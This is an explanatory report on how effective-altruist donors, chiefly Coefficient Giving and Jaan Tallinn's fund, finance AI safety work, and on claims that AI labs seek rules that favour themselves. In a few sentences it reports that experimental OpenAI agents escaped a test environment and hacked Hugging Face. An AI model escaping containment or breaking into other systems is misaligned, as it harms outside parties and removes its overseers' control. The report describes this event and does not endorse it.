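# Effective-altruist and rationalist funding in the AI risk debate, and whether AI regulation favours incumbents

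## What are the two charges, and who makes them?

Many AI researchers, and the heads of several AI companies, say that advanced AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Legislators have begun to write bills to address that danger. Critics respond with two charges about money. The funding charge is that a small set of wealthy donors, most of them close to a movement called effective altruism, has decided through its grants which AI risks people study, report on and legislate against. The capture charge is that the leading AI companies talk up the danger to obtain rules that hold back their competitors. Either charge could be true without the other, and even if both are true, they don't settle whether the systems are dangerous.

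### How effective altruism came to AI

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where money and careers do the most good. It grew from an argument the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. He argued that because anyone would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, and distance makes no moral difference, people with comforts to spare ought to give them up to save lives abroad. In 2007, according to an explainer by the news agency AFP in The Standard, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance jobs to start GiveWell, which analyses how well charities work. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main tool is expected value, which New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* explains as the value of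 an outcome multiplied by its probability. Mosquito nets score well because they are cheap and reliably cut malaria deaths.

The same calculation led part of the movement to AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose that ten trillion people might live in the future and matter as much as people alive today. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth ten million lives in expectation, more than any malaria programme could save. Longtermism is the view that protecting those future generations should be a top priority. The calculation's obvious weakness is that nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction.

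The specific fear of AI owes much to the rationalists, an online and Bay Area community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and cares about reasoning well. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily, and they found rich backers. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who gives through Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. Other adherents took jobs at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

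The people who fund the warnings, the people who issue them and the people who build the systems often know one another, which is one reason critics tend to conflate the two charges. Karnofsky once roomed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known donor in effective altruism until a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud, invested early in Anthropic. Both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists.

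### Why a rule can help a company and still be a good rule

Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation away from the public interest towards the interest of a regulated firm or another organised group. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, a law-review article against writing new statutes for new technologies, cites Stigler's conclusion that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Capture happens because a few firms stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, so they hire lobbyists and attend every hearing, while each member of the public loses too little to take part. Regulators, who often lack technical knowledge, then turn to the firms for advice. Dickinson expects the large technology companies to shape the rules meant to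 constrain them. This is a reason to look for capture in an AI statute, but it does not show that the statute has been captured.

The definition of capture is not limited to companies. A network of donors and advocacy groups is also an organised group whose members believe they have more at stake than the average voter, so the funding charge can be described as one of capture by philanthropists.

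Companies and idealists may also want the same rule. Bruce Yandle, another economist, called such coalitions "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists want a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they think the sales are wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, want the ban because it closes their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers profit, even if the two groups never meet. In the AI version, the safety advocates are the Baptists and the labs are the bootleggers, although a chief executive who fears the technology and also sells it could be both.

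*What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, from the partisan newsletter Malone News, presses the capture charge with an example from meatpacking. In 1906 Congress passed a meat-inspection law after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public. The big Chicago packers had favoured federal inspection since 1891, because it reopened European markets that had restricted American meat on sanitary grounds. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for it, and they won. The Treasury went on paying for the inspectors, while smaller packers had to meet federal requirements that the big firms could more easily afford. The newsletter treats this solely as capture.

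But people also wanted clean meat. Whether the law was justified depends on how much illness it prevented, how much it cost, how far it reduced competition, and whether a lighter rule would have worked as well. The packers' profit doesn't settle any of those questions, but it does indicate which clauses to check, starting with the one about who paid.

### Critics who disagree with one another

The people who make these charges want very different things. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the wealth hoarding and oligarchy they already wanted. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses effective altruists of sending more and more of their money to one another. Some on the left also argue that the time legislators spend on extinction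 takes time away from biased hiring software, lost wages and writers' unpaid work, and that rules on those present harms would cost the companies money now. This argument assumes that the two agendas compete for legislators' time, and not everyone on the left thinks they do. In early September 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

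Some investors and officials make the opposite complaint, that the warnings will lead to too many rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations and also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, goes further in an essay summarised in the Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. He calls effective altruism the ideological force behind the AI safety movement and accuses its adherents of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. His main example is Bankman-Fried, who promised to give his fortune away to protect humanity and stole billions from his customers. The case shows that a donor can use the movement's language as cover, but it is weak evidence about researchers funded by other donors.

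Advocates of open-source AI, who want developers to publish their models' code or trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them, worry about regulation's effect on the market. Townhall's *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, gives two reasons why sweeping regulation would shut such models out. The first is cost. The second is that open development has no central gatekeeper, so a law requiring one would make it impossible regardless of cost. Safety advocates reply that the lack of a gatekeeper is dangerous, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The two sides agree about what an open model is but disagree about whether free copying protects against concentrated power or is itself a danger.

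Vice President JD Vance belongs in more than one of these groups. Townhall quotes him telling the labs that before they ask the government for regulation, they should stop if they are building Frankenstein, and should give other companies the tools to defend themselves. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that he also wants Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks while keeping the United States ahead of China.

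The left's complaint that there are too few rules and the investors' complaint that there are too many could both be true only if laws against catastrophe multiplied while laws on present harms stalled. The case against Anthropic has a similar tension, since critics describe its chief executive sometimes as a zealot and sometimes as a monopolist. He might be both, but a zealot would lobby even for rules that hurt his own company, while a monopolist would lobby only for rules that hurt his rivals more.

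### The campaign of September 2026

The funding charge was a dispute among specialists until September 2026, when the Trump administration took it up. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported its general direction.

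Trump responded within days, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 14 September that "the whole thing is a hoax". Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reprints a post in which he predicted that the doomsayers would turn out to be "working for people" who did not wish the country well. This was the funding charge, though he named no funder. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

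A memo then circulated inside the White House, and Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. It was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House, though several later accounts call it a White House memo. He wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". He placed Amodei among the movement's builders and described the family and professional ties around him as "the Anthropic knot". He also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying any of them to Amodei. The memo is weak evidence for the funding charge. The ties are real, but they don't show what anyone did because of them.

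The administration had its own motives. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes officials who feared losing ground to China and feared that a slowdown would bring down a stock market supported by AI shares. In her view, opponents of regulation attacked the movement to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. She cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She also suggests that anti-AI feeling grew after the campaign began, but a single poll cannot show that.

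The movement's leaders replied mostly by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has for years received much more of the money (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Singer (2026) replied more angrily in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*. He called the attacks bad faith from a government that had cut aid to the world's poorest, and pointed out that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI systems might not follow human wishes. Neither man denied that the movement has influence, and Singer credited effective altruists with inspiring the lab leaders who called for a slower pace.

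### What would have happened without the money?

A leader in The Economist, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, complains that the movement's opponents find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball". Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its source. If a donor who fears AI pays for an experiment, the validity of the result depends on how the researchers ran it. Likewise, critics such as Sacks may be right about regulatory capture even though he is an investor.

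The origins of an opinion affect how much readers should trust it when they can't check it. Fifty researchers who reached a view separately are better evidence for it than fifty whom one funder chose because they already held it. Origins matter even more to the two charges, because these are claims about causes. The way to test them is to ask what people would have believed, or what laws legislatures would have passed, without the money.

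Connections alone do not show that funding changed what people thought or did. The *Stanford Review*, a partisan student paper, makes the funding charge in its strongest form in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, which alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Part of its case concerns what happened after the public learned in July 2026 that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Within days Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and the *Review* notes that he has accepted donations from Anthropic. But Lieu cited the break-in itself, and a congressman could plausibly have written that bill without any donor's influence. Funding more plausibly made a difference to an open letter that 1,300 lab employees signed the following week. Two non-profits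 with financial or professional links to EA helped to organise it, and without paid organisers the letter might have been smaller, come later or not appeared at all. Even so, nobody has shown that the signatories would have thought differently without them.

The longer history is mixed as well. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, observes that the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned about superintelligent machines in the 1950s, half a century before effective altruism existed. So the idea did not originate with the movement's money, though the money may have made an eccentric idea respectable. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at an EA conference, came very close to the critics' claim while praising the movement's AI safety pioneers. Without them, he said, "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously".

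A critic who alleges capture has to apply the test twice, once to the law and once to the market. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of one another, yet VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, counted no new laws in the eleven weeks since Amodei's essay. If the companies' appeals have produced no law, they have not yet led to capture. Where a law exists, the critic has to show that it would have been weaker, or different, without the companies' lobbying, and that competitors would have done better without the law. If hardly anyone else can afford the computing power to train a frontier model, the leading labs would be ahead with or without it.

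## Who pays for AI safety work, and how much?

AI safety work includes research on keeping AI systems under human control, tests of what those systems can do, courses for people entering the field, and proposals for laws to prevent catastrophes. Companies and governments do some of this work. A handful of private funders pay for most of the rest, and one of them, Coefficient Giving, probably pays for more than all the others together.

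### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz made at Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, began giving seriously in 2010. Other philanthropists mostly advised Tuna to follow her passions, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*, so the couple set up a research organisation to look for the causes where money would do the most good. It now also advises other donors, who by November 2025 had given more than $300 million on its advice, mostly to global health.

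Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which means recruiting and training people and starting places for them to work. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. By October 2023, the organisation's total spending on preventing harm from future AI was a little over $330 million, according to Matsakis (2023), *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

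Individual grants have grown too. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that might act against their developers, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Twelve days after his first conversation with Coefficient, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won approval for $10 million to start an institute.

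A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving defends the speed of this process by arguing that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire, which is reasonable if the forecast is right. The process also means that two people can often decide whether a new organisation exists, which is the kind of power that critics of this funding object to.

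AI has become a much larger part of Coefficient's work. Roughly a third of the around $1 billion it gave to all causes in 2025 went to AI. Global health received much more than AI safety for most of Coefficient's history, though that may not be true in 2026. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, but its AI commitments for the year are on course to exceed that.

### The other funders

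Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which publishes the amounts and recipients of its grants. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million in grants, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Twelve outside evaluators estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn stated how far he would defer to each evaluator, software turned the estimates into grant amounts, and Tallinn could then adjust the result. Nearly $10 million of the total was in matching pledges, which he pays only if other donors give too.

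The recipients are more varied than critics suggest. The largest sum, $2.04 million, went to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Money also went to the RAND Corporation, a group that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. SFF also set up a Fairness Track for applications about bias and the distribution of power. Applications aimed at fairness alone received $3.6 million, about a tenth of the total. This supports part of the left's complaint, because Tallinn funds work on present harms but gives it only a small share of the money.

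The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eleven funders with estimates for 2025 and 2026. It describes many of the numbers as best guesses. The table below combines the larger entries with the funders' own figures where they publish them.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Main recipients or subjects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Technical research, security, training and new organisations | Coefficient Giving |
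| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $350 million | Organisations it recommends to wealthy donors | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Work on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
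| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million | Research groups, policy organisations, training programmes | Survival and Flourishing Fund; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic researchers | *AI safety funder bulletin* |

These sums measure different things. Longview mostly advises donors, so its figure is largely other people's money. The $350 million estimate for 2026 comes from doubling what Longview moved in the first half of the year. The SFF total includes some funding for organisations that have little to do with AI, such as a reproductive biology company and a group preparing for food shortages after disasters.

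The table omits two well-known names because their money came in bursts. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of superintelligent AI, received its largest gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The tokens he gave were worth about $665 million on paper. Matsakis noted that the institute also had some money from Open Philanthropy.

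The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried paid for, had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and other causes by September 2022. It collapsed with his cryptocurrency exchange two months later, and many grantees lost money they had planned on. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, says effective altruists have since learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. AI safety groups would find it hard to avoid that dependence.

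### How much of the money is Coefficient's?

The bulletin's entries for 2025 total about $554 million, including $400 million (72%) from Coefficient. Its estimates for 2026 total about $1.78 billion, including $1 billion (56%) from Coefficient. So Coefficient's share is falling even though its spending has more than doubled, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are increasing their spending faster.

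The $400 million for 2025 is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million because the two figures cover different things. The higher figure is the bulletin's total of public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. Coefficient describes its own figure as covering technical safety, security and field-building, and doesn't mention policy, so the figure may leave out some policy grants. Those grants matter most to the charge that donors have shaped legislation. Using the lower figure reduces the 2025 share only to about 70%.

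The bulletin also leaves out the Future of Life Institute and most individual donors, which makes Coefficient's share look too large, and grants that Coefficient doesn't publish, which makes it look too small. It counts some money twice, because one funder sometimes gives to another. Including the OpenAI Foundation in the total is debatable, since the charity's wealth is largely shares in an AI company. Without it, Coefficient's share for 2026 rises to 65%. A fair estimate of Coefficient's share of philanthropic money is between half and two-thirds for 2026, down from around 70% the year before.

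Including government money would reduce Coefficient's share of AI safety funding only modestly. In 2023, Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, probably the best-known public body testing frontier models. Counting all of that money in 2026 would lower Coefficient's share for that year by about four percentage points.

Spending by AI companies could greatly change estimates of total safety funding, but the labs don't publish comparable figures. They also disagree about what counts as safety work, since work that makes a model follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team responsible the following year.

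Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that rate, spending 5% of revenue on safety would come to about $1.6 billion a year, more than Coefficient spends. Adding that one hypothetical budget to the total would cut Coefficient's share to under 30%. Coefficient dominates the funding of independent safety work, but nobody outside the labs can say how much of all safety work that is.

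### Grants and lobbying

Critics of the safety movement often compare its grants with company lobbying to argue that the movement has more money. In 2024 Meta reported spending $24.4 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Coefficient's $168 million for AI safety that year was almost seven times Meta's figure.

But both totals are poor measures of political influence. Most of that $168 million did not fund anything like lobbying. A grant for an experiment on model behaviour may eventually influence a senator, but so may a company's product launch, which lobbying reports don't include. The reports also leave out what companies give to think tanks, spend on advertising or put into elections.

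Grants to policy organisations are a closer comparison to corporate lobbying. Coefficient recommended about $11.5 million over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to a copy of its grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. That is nearly $5.8 million a year for one think tank, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending on lobbying in 2024. The labs have since raised their spending, and Meta's lobbying budget alone is much larger than the grant. Still, on this measure the donors have matched the labs' spending, though not that of the large technology companies.

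The same think tank shows how grant money can reach Washington through intermediaries. Rethink Priorities, an organisation linked to effective altruism, funded it when it began publishing in 2023. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million the year before to study AI governance. Tallinn's fund added $572,000 in 2025. A legislator who met the institute's staff would not have known from its name that both of the movement's best-known AI donors had helped fund it.

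Some of these groups started without money from the movement's largest donors. Matsakis reported that Eric Gastfriend, the founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said he was funding it himself, and that the AI Policy Institute had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Both groups' founders had been active in effective altruism as students or organisers, so the movement's ideas had reached groups that its largest donors did not initially fund. Tallinn later became a donor to the AI Policy Institute, giving it $1.6 million in 2025.

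### Donors with a stake in the labs

The same donors have also put money into the companies whose risks they pay people to study. The earliest important case was in 2017, when Open Philanthropy promised a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board, hoping to influence how a leading lab approached safety.

When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure was unusually frank, but the conflict of interest remained. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic. He now works at Anthropic too, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions.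 Where will it go?* The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

Anthropic's first investors came from the same circle. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, according to Wilcox (2026), an opinion column in the Blaze that is hostile to the company. The other investors included Moskovitz; the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. Bankman-Fried led a larger round in 2022. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), another hostile column, reproduces an advocacy group's post that puts that round at $580 million.

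These people and organisations handled their conflicts in different ways:

- **Moskovitz and Tuna** moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the *New York Times*, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They have not named the non-profit. Whatever it is, it will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so the move removed a private interest and left a charitable one.
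- **Tallinn** hands the first assessment of SFF applicants to outside evaluators. That limits his personal discretion, but he chooses how much weight each evaluator gets and can change the final amounts, so it is not a barrier between his investments and his grants.
- **Bankman-Fried's** interest ended with his bankruptcy. His exchange's estate sold its stake of roughly 8% in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The proceeds went to the estate, not to AI safety charities.

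Coefficient, SFF and the OpenAI Foundation together account for about 72% of the 2026 funding forecast in the bulletin. The donors behind all three have held shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Adding Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences brings the figure to almost 80%. Researchers seeking money to study the labs therefore have few places to apply if they want a donor who has never owned part of one. The shares didn't necessarily pay for the grants, since Moskovitz and Tallinn were rich before Anthropic existed.

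After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist helped carry out an independent investigation. Redwood's largest announced grant comes from Coefficient, whose main donors had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Nobody has shown that this affected the findings, and investigators without such funding might have written the same report. But OpenAI could reasonably ask about the connection, just as Anthropic's critics ask about evaluators who depend on money from people close to Anthropic.

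Tallinn's grants are some evidence that he isn't motivated only by his investment in Anthropic. He lists speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among the things he wants to fund, and all of these could cost Anthropic money. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.6 million, most of it as a matching pledge, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and which wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. It also supported AI Lab Watch, which has graded the labs on their safety practices. Donors may still be biased in a subtler way, sincerely favouring strict rules but finding it easier to believe that the lab they backed is the responsible one.

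SFF's process has its own, smaller conflict of interest. Two of the six evaluators on its Main Track, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But the Main Track recommended only $46,000 for the institute, and evaluators on a different track recommended nearly all the rest of its SFF funding. The field is small, so people who know the applicants well often work for one of them.

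### What Anthropic's listing could add

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic held the largest initial public offering in history. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each and its seven founders sold another 23 million, according to an NPR article carried by WGCU. The article discloses that Anthropic supports NPR financially. Companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to more than $107 billion, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17. Five days later they had fallen below $83, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

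Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. They own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). An Associated Press report carried by KSL values the pledge at $112 billion. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. By the spring, Transformer put it at nearly $38 billion. The pledge's value rose only because the share price did, and that price can fall just as quickly.

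UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying a TechCrunch analysis, describes three further commitments by the company and its staff. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion at a price near $95, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Employees may have pledged shares worth about $23 billion to charities of their choice. Anthropic matches those gifts three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, which could add about $53 billion.

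Those three sums make up the $156 billion in the headline, so the founders' $112 billion appears to be additional. That reading fits Anthropic's own statement that roughly a fifth of its shares will go to public benefit. The founders' pledge would account for about 8% of the company, the fund for 5%, and the staff pledges and matching for most of the rest of that fifth.

None of this is yet a budget for AI safety. The founders can withdraw their pledges, which are voluntary. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and some will put them into accounts that may not pay out to charities for years. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. At least one founder plans to give to the Trump administration's savings accounts for children. NDTV reported that when Dario Amodei defended philanthropy in January,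 his examples were the Gates Foundation and the American programme against AIDS, not AI research.

Much of it will probably go to effective-altruist causes. Amodei and two colleagues have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. More than 60 current and former employees have too, according to a *Financial Times* count that Dagens PS cites. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective-altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and charities also supported this expectation.

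If Anthropic's founders gave 1% of their $112 billion to AI safety each year, that would be $1.1 billion, slightly more than Coefficient's expected total for 2026. Coefficient's share of the field's funding would fall from 56% to about a third. The field would depend less on one couple but far more on people whose fortunes came from a single lab. Their gifts would shrink if Anthropic's share price fell, so a safety group that exposed a serious fault in the company's models could reduce its own future income.

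Anthropic says that its fund's equity won't pay for lobbying or political giving and that it will report on the fund's activities. However, the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, as The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains. Unlike a private foundation, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, points out that with a company "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". The limits on lobbying and political giving also don't bind founders and employees who give their own money.

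Existing funders are already acting on the prospect of this money. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity non-profit, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that if Anthropic's staff would soon be giving large sums, donations made before then were worth more than later ones. Coefficient takes the same view, and gives the expected arrival of new donors as one of its two reasons for helping its grantees expand now. Some of the growth in safety organisations during 2026 therefore depends on a forecast of what Anthropic's shareholders will do with their wealth, and the organisations will have hired staff before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

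## Can grants shape what a research field believes, and have they here?

A donor can change what a research field believes by persuading the people in it or by changing who works in it. Donors can do the second by funding people whose work they find convincing, which can shift the balance of opinion in the field even if no one changes their mind. Critics of AI safety funding often write as if researchers had sold their opinions, which would be hard to prove and is probably rare.

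### Who stays in the field

Suppose that 1,000 newcomers try AI research and that 10% of them think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Without grants, one in ten of each group stays, so the field ends up with 10 worried researchers and 90 others. If a donor then pays for fellowships and jobs that make the worried newcomers three times as likely to stay, the field has 30 worried researchers and the same 90 others. The worried share rises from 10% to 25% (30 of 120) without anyone changing their mind or losing a job.

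The effect compounds because people leave research at several career stages. If grants again triple the worried group's chances of moving from a first job to a permanent one, that group becomes half the field. One more such stage would bring it to three-quarters. These numbers are only an illustration. To measure the real advantage, someone would have to record newcomers' beliefs and then see who stayed.

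Grantmakers can favour one outlook without meaning to. A grantmaker who has concluded that AI systems with the wrong goals are the greatest danger will naturally think better of a proposal that starts from the same premise. At Coefficient Giving, two people can usually approve a grant without having to persuade a sceptical panel. If most of the grantmakers share an assumption, it can affect many decisions before anyone challenges it.

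The same funders pay for much of the training that leads into the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers charity within effective altruism, notes that some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but that few of them have what employers want. With so many applicants, employers may be selecting for skill alone or partly for a shared outlook, and we can't tell which from the number of applicants.

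Field-building also involves open persuasion. AI companies can offer pay that safety groups can't match, so 80,000 Hours advises recruiters to compete by making compelling arguments. Friendship helps too. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that people's accounts of how they entered the field often began with a workshop or another in-person event. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had met people in effective-altruist clothing who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." People who stay for the community may later come to accept the ideas, in which case a grant that only kept them involved has helped to change their minds.

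### Which questions they work on

A call for proposals can treat a disputed claim as true before any research begins. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives the example of grants that OpenAI launched in 2023 for "technical research towards the alignment and safety of superhuman AI systems". A researcher who doubted that such systems were coming could still apply, but would have to write the proposal as if they were.

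The definition of the field works in a similar way. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, compares a research community that tries to prevent any harm from AI with one that confines itself to catastrophes. It argues that the narrower community would do less to reduce harm, because it would turn away useful projects and experts and miss what it could learn about large failures from small ones. Although these communities are imagined, and a donor could answer that a field without boundaries wastes money, the argument does show why the label on a grant programme matters.

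Money can also free researchers to work on a donor's question. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to do research rather than teach for a term. Ahmed told Hendrix that the professors saw this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the project behind it. They may have had no view about extinction, but they had more time for one set of problems and less for others.

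Prizes work like calls for proposals, except that the donor pays after seeing the answer. Donors sometimes use them to invite and reward disagreement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its own estimates of AI risk, and one of the first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within decades. But Open Philanthropy still chose the question, and nobody could win by arguing that the money should go to a different one.

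Conferences and forums turn scattered opinions into a shared agenda. The clearest case is a meeting that the Future of Life Institute organised in Puerto Rico in January 2015. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes the open letter that followed, which had a research agenda attached and which more than 8,000 people signed. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for grants on similar questions. Another conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed, and more than a dozen other groups then published their own. Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre on existential risk that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, so he was not a neutral observer. His account partly fits the charge that funding shaped the field's beliefs, because the organisers deliberately built a field. But it also shows researchers agreeing on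 an agenda before most of the money arrived.

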